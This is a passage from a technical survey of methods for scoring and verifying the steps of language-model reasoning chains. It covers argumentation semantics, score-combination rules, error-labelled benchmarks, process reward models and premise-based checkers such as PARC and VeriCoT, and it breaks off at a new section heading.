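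With other base scores, the two semantics can disagree. If the claim starts at 0.48, the same two arguments raise it to 0.53 under DF-QuAD but only to 0.485 under quadratic energy, so with a threshold of 0.5 the claim is "true" under the first and "false" under the second. The semantics can also disagree from a base score of 0.5 when one side has several arguments. Two supporters at 0.5 have a total of 0.75 under DF-QuAD and 1 under quadratic energy. Against one attacker at 0.8, the claim ends at 0.475 under DF-QuAD and 0.52 under quadratic energy.

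Freedman and colleagues count a claim with a strength of exactly 0.5 as false, while Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, count it as true. A claim with a neutral base score and no arguments on either side therefore gets opposite verdicts in the two systems. Freedman and colleagues chose 0.5 as the threshold because it suits true-or-false claims, and did not tune it.

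The differences are larger when an objection is certain. An attacker with strength 1 and no supporter to offset it reduces any claim's strength to 0 under DF-QuAD but only halves it under quadratic energy. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, find the 0 counterintuitive because the claim's base score no longer affects the result. Their criticism is fair when the objection is a rival opinion, but when a calculator result contradicts a multiplication, the step should fall to 0 rather than keep half its strength.

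The behavior in their other examples is harder to defend. DF-QuAD gives a claim with a base score of 1 and one attacker at 1 a strength of 0. Adding another attacker and a supporter, both at 1, returns the claim to 1, because S and T are now both 1. Under quadratic energy, two certain attackers reduce the claim to 0.2, and it stays at 0.2 with 1,002 attackers and 1,000 supporters, although the two sides are then almost even. Alfano and colleagues propose new formulas that take the size of both sides into account. In one of them, seven attackers against five supporters leave the claim at 0.9. Whether that is better than quadratic energy's 0.2 depends on what the numbers are supposed to mean.

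### Combining step scores without a graph

Most systems that score a chain step by step don't build a graph at all. They give each step a score and then combine the scores into one. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, define three ways to do this for a process reward model: take the lowest score, the last score or the mean. Multiplying the scores is a fourth common choice. The rules give very different results:

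| Rule | Five steps at 0.9 | The same, but the third step at 0.1 | Twenty steps at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Suppose each score is the probability that its step is correct, and one wrong step makes the whole chain wrong. If errors are independent, the product of the scores is the probability that the chain is correct. Independence is not needed if each score is the probability that its step is correct *given* that all earlier steps are correct.

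The minimum is the highest score for the whole chain that is consistent with the separate step scores. It is exact only if the weakest step is wrong whenever any other step is wrong. At the other extreme, if five steps each have a 10% chance of error and no two are ever wrong together, the chain contains an error half the time. Five scores of 0.9 are therefore compatible with anything from 0.5 to 0.9 for the whole chain, including their product, 0.59.

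The mean is the expected share of correct steps. It suits tasks whose steps contribute separately, such as listing symptoms, but in a derivation it lets good steps offset one that invalidates the conclusion. A model could also raise its score by adding obvious remarks.

Using only the last score makes sense if the scorer accounts for everything the last step depends on. If the scorer checks only whether each step follows from the previous ones, an accumulation error gets a high score and the total does not reflect the original mistake.

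The product depends on how finely someone divides the chain. If a model writes one inference as two steps and the scorer gives each 0.9, the product falls from 0.9 to 0.81 although the reasoning hasn't changed. None of the four rules accounts for a model withdrawing a wrong step and replacing it, so the minimum and the product lower a chain's score for a mistake the model has already corrected. A graph can account for this, because the wrong step no longer has an arrow to the conclusion.

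Zeng and colleagues use the scores in one of their methods to choose the best of several chains, which only requires the scores to rank the chains correctly. Accepting or rejecting a single chain at a threshold is more demanding because the score's actual value matters.

### Independent reasons and premises needed together

DF-QuAD calculates total support as the probability that at least one of several independent events happens. The formula therefore suits cases where each reason is enough on its own to justify the conclusion. In the insurance case, either lateness (A) or excluded damage (D) is enough to justify rejection, and having both supports rejection more strongly than having only one.

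A derivation, by contrast, needs all of its premises. To conclude that the claim arrived 40 days after the loss, one needs both the date of the loss and the date of arrival. Suppose the date of the loss has a strength of 0.9 and the date of arrival only 0.1, perhaps because the stamp is illegible. If a system treats both dates as ordinary supporters of a conclusion with a base score of 0.5, DF-QuAD gives S = 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 and a final strength of 0.955. Quadratic energy gives a final strength of 0.75.

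The argument can be no more reliable than its weaker premise. If the conclusion were "both dates are right", its probability could not exceed 0.1. The 40 days could be correct by luck or for another reason, but that would be a different argument. The bad premise even helps a little, since the good one alone would give 0.95.

Repeating a reason causes a similar error. Under DF-QuAD, one supporter at 0.7 raises a claim from 0.5 to 0.85, and adding a paraphrase of the same reason, also at 0.7, raises it further to 0.955. This is a practical risk when a language model writes the supporters, because it can easily produce the same reason twice in different words.

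The mismatch comes from what the nodes represent. *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability* distinguishes two ways of understanding an argument: as a statement, or as an inferential structure. In ASPIC+, the argument for 40 days contains the two dates as sub-arguments, so they don't have to appear as supporters. In ArgLLMs, each node is a single short text, and any reason for it becomes a supporter. In *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure*, Prakken keeps the inferential view and defines an argument's probability as the probability that all its premises and conclusions are true together, which here cannot exceed 0.1.

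One repair is to let a set of premises support a conclusion jointly. Rapberger, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation*, do this for a formalism in which arguments rest on open assumptions. In their example, an argument against having a picnic requires both bad weather and absent friends. Multiplying the weights of these two premises, 0.1 and 0.2, gives the joint attack a strength of 0.02, while taking the minimum gives 0.1. Under DF-QuAD, the picnic's strength then falls from 1 to 0.98 or 0.9, respectively. Rapberger and colleagues require, among other things, that a set is never stronger than its weakest member and that adding a fully certain member doesn't change the set's strength. The product and the minimum meet all their requirements, whereas the sum and the maximum fail most of them.

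Joint support is not enough if the conclusion keeps a base score of 0.5. Even weak support can only raise a score, so the dates' joint support of 0.09 brings the DF-QuAD score to 0.545, still above the threshold. A step that depends entirely on its premises should start at 0, which gives a DF-QuAD score of 0.09. But quadratic energy handles a base score of 0 badly, since two certain premises would raise the conclusion only to 0.5.

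Another repair turns the doubt about each premise into an attack. The conclusion starts at 1, and a premise with strength p becomes an attacker with strength 1 − p. Here the attackers have strengths 0.1 and 0.9, so DF-QuAD's total attack is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91, which leaves the conclusion at 0.09. In general, a conclusion that starts at b ends at b × p₁ × p₂ × …, so this method turns DF-QuAD into the product rule. A missing premise becomes an attacker with strength 1 and reduces the step to 0.

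| Treatment of the premises | 0.9 and 0.1, DF-QuAD | 0.9 and 0.1, quadratic energy | Both certain, DF-QuAD | Both certain, quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate supporters, base 0.5 | 0.955 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Joint support (product), base 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.504 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Joint support (product), base 0 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Doubts as attackers, base 1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

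The system must also stop representing sound premises as supporters. If the sound date supports the conclusion at 0.9 and the objection to the other date attacks it at 0.9, they cancel out and the conclusion stays at its base score. Adding a second sound premise as a supporter would raise the conclusion above its base score, even if the objection is fatal.

Rago, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs*, score each premise of a statement and then multiply the scores. Their example statement, which has a weight of 0.8, is that climate change is human-caused because emissions and temperatures are rising. Each of the two premises starts at √0.8, or 0.894, so that their product is 0.8 if no evidence is added. Evidence for and against the emissions premise raises its score to 0.916, evidence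 for the temperature premise raises its score to 0.957, and the product becomes 0.877. An older semantics, which multiplies the weights of the statement and its supporting evidence, gives 0.432.

This method still treats a supporter with a strength of 0.1 as weak evidence in favour. It gives 0.71 for the two dates when the step has a weight of 0.5. Somebody has to attack the doubtful date to lower the result. A strength of 0.1 can mean "there is little evidence for this" or "this is probably false", and a system's designers have to decide which before choosing a formula.

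Rago and colleagues also prove that two attractive requirements conflict. The first gives a statement with an unsupported premise a strength of 0, and the second lets a statement with no supporters or attackers keep its weight. A checker that adopts the first would fail a chain for any unsupported premise, even one that no reader would question. Under the second, a chain keeps its initial score however little evidence it offers.

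### What the formal properties guarantee

Researchers usually defend a graded semantics by proving that it has certain properties. For example, an argument without supporters or attackers keeps its base score, an argument with strength 0 has no effect on others, and an argument with no path to a claim cannot change that claim's strength. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both have these properties.

Monotonicity means that strengthening an attacker never helps the argument it attacks, and strengthening a supporter never harms the argument it supports. Yin and colleagues prove this for both semantics in graphs without loops, if only one path leads from the changed argument to its target. With several paths, strengthening an argument can raise or lower the target's strength, since a fact may support a conclusion directly and also support an objection to it. Reasoning chains often contain several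 paths because later steps reuse earlier ones.

The guarantee is only that an attacker never strengthens a claim, so adding one may have no effect. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.7 and attackers at 1 and 0.6. DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.35. Removing the weaker attacker leaves that strength unchanged, because the other attacker already brings the total attack to its maximum of 1. This probably explains why Alfano and colleagues list DF-QuAD as failing monotonicity. DF-QuAD fails five of their twelve principles and quadratic energy satisfies all twelve, yet under quadratic energy a thousand arguments on each side can cancel out and leave a claim's strength unchanged.

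Monotonicity also does not prevent the mistake about the two dates. In any semantics with this property, adding a supporter never lowers the strength of a conclusion. If the graph shows an almost certainly false premise as a supporter, adding that premise therefore leaves the conclusion as strong as before or stronger.

For ArgLLMs, Freedman and colleagues define two further properties, which concern a user's ability to contest a result. Each argument in their tree has exactly one path to the claim. It is a *pro* argument if the path contains an even number of attacks and a *con* argument if the number is odd, so an attack on an attacker counts as pro. The properties are:

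- *Base score contestability*: raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and raising that of a con argument never raises it.
- *Argument relation contestability*: adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

DF-QuAD has both properties. In one of the paper's examples, the system wrongly labelled a claim false. A user spotted a fallacy in the attacking argument and cut its base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the label to true. The extended version of the paper, *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (2024), states stronger properties for quadratic energy, under which every such change alters the claim's strength unless that strength is already 1. Base scores at the ends of the scale are an exception. If an argument starts at 1 and nothing attacks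 it, new support for it cannot change any strength.

These results guarantee the direction of a change but not its size, and they don't ensure that the final strength is correct. A formula that ignored every argument and always returned the claim's base score would satisfy both properties as Freedman and colleagues define them for DF-QuAD. Still, a user who edits an ArgLLM's graph knows that the edit won't move the claim's strength in the wrong direction, whereas a follow-up prompt to a language model comes with no such guarantee.

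Yin and colleagues let users contest an argument's relevance separately from its truth. Each attack or support has a weight, which multiplies the strength of the argument it comes from. Their algorithm searches for weights that give the claim a strength the user has chosen. In the case with a supporter at 0.7 and an attacker at 0.6, reducing the supporter's weight from 1 to about 0.86 lowers the claim's strength to 0.5. This is useful for a film recommendation, where the user's taste is the standard, but in a dispute about facts, finding weights that produce the chosen strength is not evidence that the strength is correct.

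### Why a strength is not a probability

Scores are calibrated if they match how often steps are correct, so about 80% of the steps that score 0.8 should be correct. None of the properties above implies calibration. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy both satisfy monotonicity in the form that Yin and colleagues prove, but they give 0.955 and 0.75 to the same conclusion from the same base scores. At most one of these scores can match how often the conclusion is correct in such cases.

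The base scores are themselves uncertain. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies graded semantics to online debates, calls the choice of initial strengths "critical yet underexplored". In ArgLLMs, a language model supplies them. It is prompted for "well-calibrated" estimates, but that doesn't make them calibrated. The model is also asked to consider both whether an argument is true and how well it supports its target, so its answer isn't the probability of any single event. Han and colleagues separate the two in one version of their system, using the argument's validity as its base score and the relation's validity as a weight.

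Freedman and colleagues point out that people would disagree about the strength of an argument, so they judge the scores by whether the final verdicts are accurate. This is a reasonable test of the system, and ArgLLMs did about as well as ordinary step-by-step prompting. But it checks only which side of 0.5 a claim's score falls on, so a true claim counts as a success whether it scores 0.51 or 0.99.

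Even perfectly calibrated base scores would not make the resulting strengths probabilities, because the formulas don't account for how errors depend on one another. Some argumentation systems do compute probabilities, but Alfano and colleagues explain that these systems consider every combination of arguments that might be present, which can mean an exponential number of graphs, whereas a graded semantics needs a single pass through a graph without loops. *Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) instead interprets a strength as the conditional probability of an argument given a particular assignment of strengths, but this interpretation doesn't satisfy some of the laws of classical probability.

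A team with enough labelled steps could measure calibration directly by counting how often steps with a strength near 0.8 are correct, then replace 0.8 with that frequency. If the new numbers keep the old order, the AUROC stays the same, so this would help set a threshold but not tell good steps from bad ones. The corrected numbers would apply only to chains similar to the labelled ones.

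## Benchmarks with labelled errors and checks of each step against its premises

Setting a threshold or calibrating a checker requires reasoning chains whose faulty steps are already marked. Since 2024, researchers have published several such collections, most of them made up of solutions to mathematics problems. These benchmarks measure how often a checker finds a known error. Researchers can also use them to test checking each step against its own premises instead of everything written before it, an idea close to formal argumentation.

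### What counts as a faulty step

REVEAL covers questions about general knowledge. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) had five people label each chain. The annotators marked whether each step was relevant and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They compared each fact with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. For each inference, they assumed the stated facts were true and judged only whether the step followed. For example, a chain might say that Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, and conclude that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the inference counts as correct.

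Annotators still disagreed often. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 224 of 1,226 chains because fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on some step. Steps labelled "unsupported" can also be true, as were 21 of the 40 that the team rechecked.

ProcessBench, also from 2024, has a simpler label. Experts read 3,400 mathematics solutions and marked the first wrong step in each, or recorded that there was none. The problems range from school arithmetic to olympiad questions and come from four existing sets, which *GPRM* (2026) lists as GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for a newer benchmark, because once a step uses a wrong result, it is hard to say whether that step is itself wrong.

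Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* by having GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions. Volunteers inspected a tenth of the results and approved over 92% of the edits. The benchmark has nine categories. Two cover redundant and circular steps. Four cover false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a field where they don't hold, and false claims made with great confidence. Two more cover missing conditions and statements with small, deceptive changes. The ninth contains several correct solutions to the same problem, to test whether a checker wrongly flags them. The benchmark partly measures style, because it counts a redundant step as a fault even if the step is true and nothing defeats it.

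*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains the hardest material. It uses 80 recent competition problems, most of which call for a proof, with solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. A step fails if it contains a mistake, rests on an earlier mistake, or uses a result without justifying it.

| Benchmark | Chains | Source of the labels | Treatment of steps after an error |
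|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 1,002 answers to general-knowledge questions | Five annotators per chain | No logic label after a faulty inference |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 mathematics solutions | Experts | No label after the first error |
| PRMBench | 6,216 mathematics cases, mostly with inserted errors | GPT-4o, with people checking 10% | A label for every step |
| Hard2Verify | 200 solutions to competition problems | Mathematicians | Wrong if they build on the error |

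The last column affects how to interpret a score. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 3 and every later step builds on the mistake. A checker has to find only step 3 in ProcessBench, but all eight steps from 3 to 10 in Hard2Verify's step-by-step task. A checker that tests only whether each step follows from the previous ones would find step 3 and miss the other seven.

### Scores up to 2026

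ProcessBench measures the share of flawed solutions in which a checker names exactly the first wrong step, and the share of flawless solutions that it passes. Its F1 is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies (*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, 2026), which differs from the usual F1. A checker with 60% on flawed solutions and 90% on flawless ones scores 72, and a checker that passes everything scores 0. Hard2Verify uses the same formula under the name "balanced F1".

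Identifying the exact step where a solution first goes wrong is harder than noticing that it contains an error, but a checker can sometimes do it by chance. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), strategies that used only a step's position found the first error in 19% to 23% of flawed solutions, depending on the problem set. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, found it in 52% of flawed solutions on GSM8K but only 33% on the harder Omni-MATH, which is much closer to guessing.

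The early results are now mainly of historical interest. On REVEAL, PaLM 2 was the best at judging inferences, with an F1 of 78 averaged over sound and faulty steps. It scored 76 when it judged a chain step by step and 62 when it gave one verdict on the whole chain. On PRMBench in early 2025, people scored 83.8 and the best models 68.8. Many checkers accepted far too many faulty steps. One process reward model, ReasonEval-7B, correctly judged 95.5% of sound steps but only 21.2% of faulty ones.

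Leniency also explains much of the spread on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 reached 86 when it judged every step and 70 when it had to name the first error. Llama 3.3 70B, which scores 58 on ProcessBench, scored 2.5 at naming the first error. Its two reported averages imply that it passed nearly all the flawless solutions and found the error in about 1% of the flawed ones. In one case Pandit and colleagues examined, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only a single input. The human graders rejected the step, but another open model accepted it.

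Sun and colleagues provide newer figures, including some for GPT-5.5, which dates from April 2026. Their benchmark, LSR-Ben, has 3,595 reasoning chains covering four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three annotators marked the first error in each chain and its type, and tried to settle disagreements by exchanging reasons over two rounds. The team discarded about 15% of the chains because the annotators reached no majority or found no error in a chain with a wrong final answer.

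| Checker | ProcessBench | LSR-Ben (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| VersaPRM, a process reward model trained beyond mathematics | 51.5 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.5, answering directly | 72.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning first | 80.1 | 58.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, answering directly | 83.4 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, reasoning first | 84.4 | 64.4 |

Every checker in the table does worse outside mathematics. The two general-purpose models also fail in different ways. When answering directly, GPT-5.5 missed the first error in 18% of flawed chains, but in 42% it objected to a step before the labelled error. Both rates were about 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Some of the early objections may be fair, since annotators can miss errors, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-5.5 was too strict.

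### How process reward models learn to score steps

Developers usually make a process reward model by retraining a language model on labelled steps. People can provide the labels, as in PRM800K, a 2023 dataset that contains human judgments on the steps of mathematics solutions. PRMBench's correct solutions come from this dataset.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers produce labels automatically. In a common method, a program cuts a chain off after a given step and has a language model finish it several times. The step's label depends on how many of these completions reach the known answer, so nobody has to read the step.

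A step label based on a model's completions measures whether the solution can still succeed, which Pandit and colleagues point out is different from whether the step is correct. Suppose a model writes "17 × 24 = 418" and half of the completions correct this to 408. The false step then gets a fairly good label. A correct step can get a bad label if the problem is too hard for the model that writes the completions. These labels also require a known final answer, which a proof doesn't have. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that a process reward model trained on automatic pseudo-labels got a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and that the model with the best result was trained on large-scale step labels.

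Process reward models lose most of their advantage when the material changes. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scores 78 on ProcessBench but only 37 on Hard2Verify, although both test mathematics. On LSR-Ben, the four best process reward models missed 53% of first errors on average, and 67% of those caused by false background knowledge. The last figure is unsurprising, because training on algebra teaches a model little about chemistry. VersaPRM, which was trained on more subjects, beats most mathematical models of its size on LSR-Ben but loses to one nine times larger.

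A process reward model that is poor at finding faulty steps can still be useful for choosing among several answers. Song and colleagues had seven of these models each pick one of eight solutions, and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between success at picking and the PRMBench score. Math-Shepherd-7B scored 47 on PRMBench, below random guessing, but picked slightly better than a Qwen model that scored 65.5. The correlation is weak evidence because the seven models varied so little, all picking the right answer between 72.7% and 75.1% of the time. Even so, a model's success at picking answers does not show that it can find faulty steps.

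### Premise-augmented reasoning chains

Most of these checkers read the question and all the preceding steps before judging a step. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) suspected that irrelevant text distracts the checker. Their method, PARC, first identifies which earlier steps each step depends on. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any were removed.

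PARC has three stages:

1. For each step, a language model reads the chain so far and lists the step's premises. Linking every step to its premises turns the chain into a graph.
2. The model looks at each step alone for mathematical errors, then checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises. It does not see the rest of the chain.
3. A program walks through the graph. If a step passed both checks but at least one of its premises is wrong, the program marks it as an accumulation error.

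In the insurance case, suppose a model writes: (1) the loss happened on 1 March; (2) the claim arrived on 10 April; (3) so it arrived after 50 days; (4) the limit is 30 days; (5) so the claim is 20 days late. Step 3 has an error of its own, because the gap is 40 days. Step 5 subtracts correctly but uses step 3 as a premise, so it is an accumulation error. Step 4 stands because it doesn't depend on either of them. ASPIC+ gives the same result. The graph also helps with repair, because it shows that only steps 3 and 5 need rewriting.

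To test PARC, Mukherjee and colleagues built a dataset called PERL. Llama 3.1 8B wrote solutions to problems from four mathematics collections, and the team sampled 50 solutions with correct answers and 50 with incorrect ones from each collection. GPT-4o created more flawed solutions by inserting errors into correct ones and adjusting the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview then labelled the premises and errors. Two of the researchers inspected 71 samples and disagreed with the premise labels in four and the error labels in five. PERL's ground truth therefore consists mostly of labels generated by a model, though they are fairly accurate.

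Finding premises was the easy part of the task. Llama 3.1 70B found at least 96% of the labelled premises in each of the four collections, and GPT-4o found about 90% or more. Both also listed some steps that weren't premises, but an extra premise is only a distraction and matters less than a missing one, which can make a sound step look unsupported. Asking about one pair of steps at a time needed many more queries and generally gave worse results, because the models tended to include indirect premises.

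For six of the seven models, checking against premises raised the average accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points over checking against the whole preceding text. GPT-4o, for example, rose from 69% to 80% on GSM8K. The exception was the smallest Llama model, which lost 5 points on MATH. The next table shows where the gain came from. It gives the percentage of each kind of step that the checker classified correctly in GSM8K chains with incorrect answers.

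| Checker and context | Sound steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole preceding text | 97 | 61 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 89 | 75 | 58 |
| GPT-4o, whole preceding text | 96 | 48 | 13 |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94 | 55 | 45 |

The largest improvement is in detecting accumulation errors, which a program traces in PARC but the model must trace itself in the baseline. Much of the average gain may therefore come from the program's tracing rather than from better judgment of single steps. Models also detected errors inserted by GPT-4o more easily than natural ones. With PARC, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in GSM8K chains with inserted errors, against 65% in chains with natural errors. PRMBench scores may therefore overstate how well models detect natural errors.

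A later comparison is less favourable to PARC. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) compares it with whole-chain checking on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, using four models. PARC located more errors with two models and fewer with the other two, and it wrongly rejected more flawless chains with three. Under PARC, ProcessBench's F1 score, which combines accuracy on flawed and flawless chains, rose from 63 to 69 with one model, fell from 77 to 72 and from 79 to 74 with two others, and stayed at 80 with the fourth. ProcessBench counts only the first error, so PARC gets no credit for tracing that error's consequences. The paper's own method, PRO, distinguishes the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it arose, and it does better than whole-chain checking with all four models.

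The case for narrow context is stronger for long proofs. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a language model first rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The model then checks each module, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. One flawed solution showed that a set cannot contain both *d* and −*d*, but later treated this as meaning that all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. The two statements appeared close together in one module, and the checker caught the difference.

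Barkallah and colleagues ran this method eight times per proof on Hard2Verify with GPT-5.4 mini. The method and direct checking each found about 90% of the wrong steps, but the method flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof. They also tested it with GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which mathematicians had found 24 errors. A single run found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct checking. About three in four objections were justified under either method. Only three of the 16 proofs were correct, so this test provides little evidence about how the method handles correct proofs.

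### Translating the steps into logic

In PARC, a language model still decides whether a step follows from its premises. VeriCoT, from Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, leaves that decision to Z3, a program that can determine whether one logical formula follows from others. It processes a chain one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about "all" and "some". If it fails repeatedly, VeriCoT reports the step as untranslatable.
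2. Z3 tests the formula against everything accepted so far. If they conflict, VeriCoT reports a contradiction. If the formula follows, VeriCoT accepts the step.
3. If neither is true, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source documents or common sense. It translates them too, and VeriCoT drops any that conflict with what it has accepted.
4. Z3 tests the step again with the new premises. If the step still doesn't follow, VeriCoT reports it as ungrounded.

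A chain of reasoning might state that Charlie was born in 2005 and is therefore at most 18 in 2023. The second statement does not follow from the first by logic alone, so VeriCoT adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. With that premise, the step passes. "At most 15" would fail, because the premise only supports "at most 18". The added premise serves as a warrant in Toulmin's sense, and the user can read it and object to it.

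A model asked for a premise can invent one, and Z3 will accept "the sky is purple" if nothing earlier contradicts it. VeriCoT therefore has an optional stage in which an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, reviews the added premises. The judge rated 87% to 96% of the premises from documents as grounded in their source and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable, but no person confirmed these figures.

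Feng and colleagues ran VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). A simplified version without the search for premises passed 3% of the chains on the logic puzzles, compared with 45% for the full method. They call the share of correct answers among passed chains "precision", but they had no human labels for the steps. The last column shows the share of correct answers among failed chains, calculated from their figures.

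| Task | Chains that passed | Correct answers among passed chains | Correct answers among failed chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 45% | 94% | 61% |
| Biomedical questions | 25% | 84% | 80% |
| Tax law | 15% | 87% | 79% |

Failing the check suggests a wrong answer in the logic puzzles, but it is little guide to whether the answer is wrong in the other two tasks. The chains that failed there may have reached correct answers by bad reasoning, which a step checker should catch, or VeriCoT may have rejected good reasoning that it couldn't translate or ground. Telling these explanations apart would require labelled steps.

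### The false-alarm problem

A small error rate per step produces a large error rate over a long chain. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, and its errors are independent. The probability that it passes every step of a flawless 20-step chain is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so it wrongly flags at least one step in about 64% of such chains.

| Sound steps wrongly flagged | Flawless 5-step chains flagged | Flawless 20-step chains flagged | Flawless 100-step chains flagged |
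|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.26% | 1% | 5% | 23% |

A checker whose errors are independent must accept about 99.74% of sound steps to flag only 5% of flawless 20-step chains. If its errors are not independent, a checker that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps can flag anywhere from 5% of flawless 20-step chains, when the errors cluster in a few chains, to all of them, when no two errors fall in the same chain.

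PARC's false alarms come in groups, because wrongly flagging a step causes it to label the later steps that depend on that step as accumulation errors. This may partly explain why, on MATH solutions with correct answers, Llama 3.1 70B classified 96% of steps correctly when given the whole text but 78% when given only the premises. A user would see many steps marked red because of one mistake by the checker. If the display shows the graph, the user may need to check only the first of them.

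False alarms also outnumber correct flags when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 steps are faulty, a checker that catches 80% of faulty steps and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones will flag 16 faulty steps and 49 sound ones, so only about a quarter of its objections are justified. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, report a similar pattern for ReasonDiag, a system that combines PARC's method of finding premises with web searches to check facts and Z3 to check logic. They tested it with GPT-5 on 13 long chains, in which annotators had labelled 1,171 sentences. ReasonDiag had a recall of 80% and a precision of 31%. A simple prompt that asked GPT-5 about each sentence had a recall of 66%, a precision of 43% and a higher F1.

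The low precision was partly deliberate. ReasonDiag flags a factual claim if it finds no evidence or conflicting evidence, and Z3 rejects any step that leaves a small assumption unstated. The designers reason that a person can dismiss a false alarm quickly but may never find an error the system missed. This makes sense if somebody reads every flag, but an automatic system that rejected any chain with a flagged step would throw away most of its good chains.

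Running the checker several times doesn't remove the problem. Barkallah and colleagues count a step as wrong if any of eight runs flags it, which catches more errors but can add false alarms and never removes them. Pandit and colleagues found that majority voting over up to 16 quick judgments from one model, gpt-oss-20B, hardly improved on a single judgment. Letting the same model reason for longer raised its balanced F1 from 60 to 71.

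Long chains are harder in practice too. When answering directly, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores lowest on the two LSR-Ben subjects with the longest chains, deductive reasoning (48) and analogical reasoning (55). Deductive chains average 21 steps. The subjects also differ in other ways, so length may not be the only cause.

### Exceptions and shared mistakes

These experiments support the claim that checkers can often locate a local error in mathematics or formal logic, where a step either follows from its premises or doesn't. In the insurance case, a step can follow from its premises by a good rule and still fail because of an exception elsewhere. None of the four benchmarks labels steps that an exception defeats. PRMBench comes closest with its category for rules used outside their field, on which people scored 81 and the best model 74. That category still differs from the insurance case, because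 a theorem's conditions are part of its statement, while a waiver can be on any page of the file.

Checking each step against its premises alone could hide an exception. Suppose a chain mentions the waiver in step 2, then ignores it and concludes in step 6 that the claim is too late. The premises of step 6 are the 40 days and the 30-day limit. The waiver isn't one of them, so PARC removes it as irrelevant text, and step 6 looks sound. A checker that reads the whole chain still has the waiver in its input. To fix this, a system would have to collect possible objections to each step as well as its premises.

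VeriCoT has a related difficulty, because in first-order logic new premises never cancel a conclusion that already follows. If a model translates the policy as "the insurer rejects every claim that arrives after 30 days", Z3 will derive the rejection whether or not the insurer waived the limit. The waiver matters only if the translation includes it as a condition, or if another premise makes the waiver conflict with the rejection. VeriCoT passes the fewest chains in tax law, which has many rules with exceptions, but the published results do not separate the effect of exceptions from other causes.

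A checker may also share the writer's mistake. If the model that wrote the chain and the model that translates it into logic misread a clause in the same way, Z3 will confirm that everything follows. Hard2Verify provides some evidence about shared mistakes, because three of its checkers also wrote the solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so the errors in them may be harder to detect. Separating the two explanations would require solutions from different models with equally difficult errors, and none of these benchmarks controls for that.

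## Scores based on the role each sentence plays in the argument

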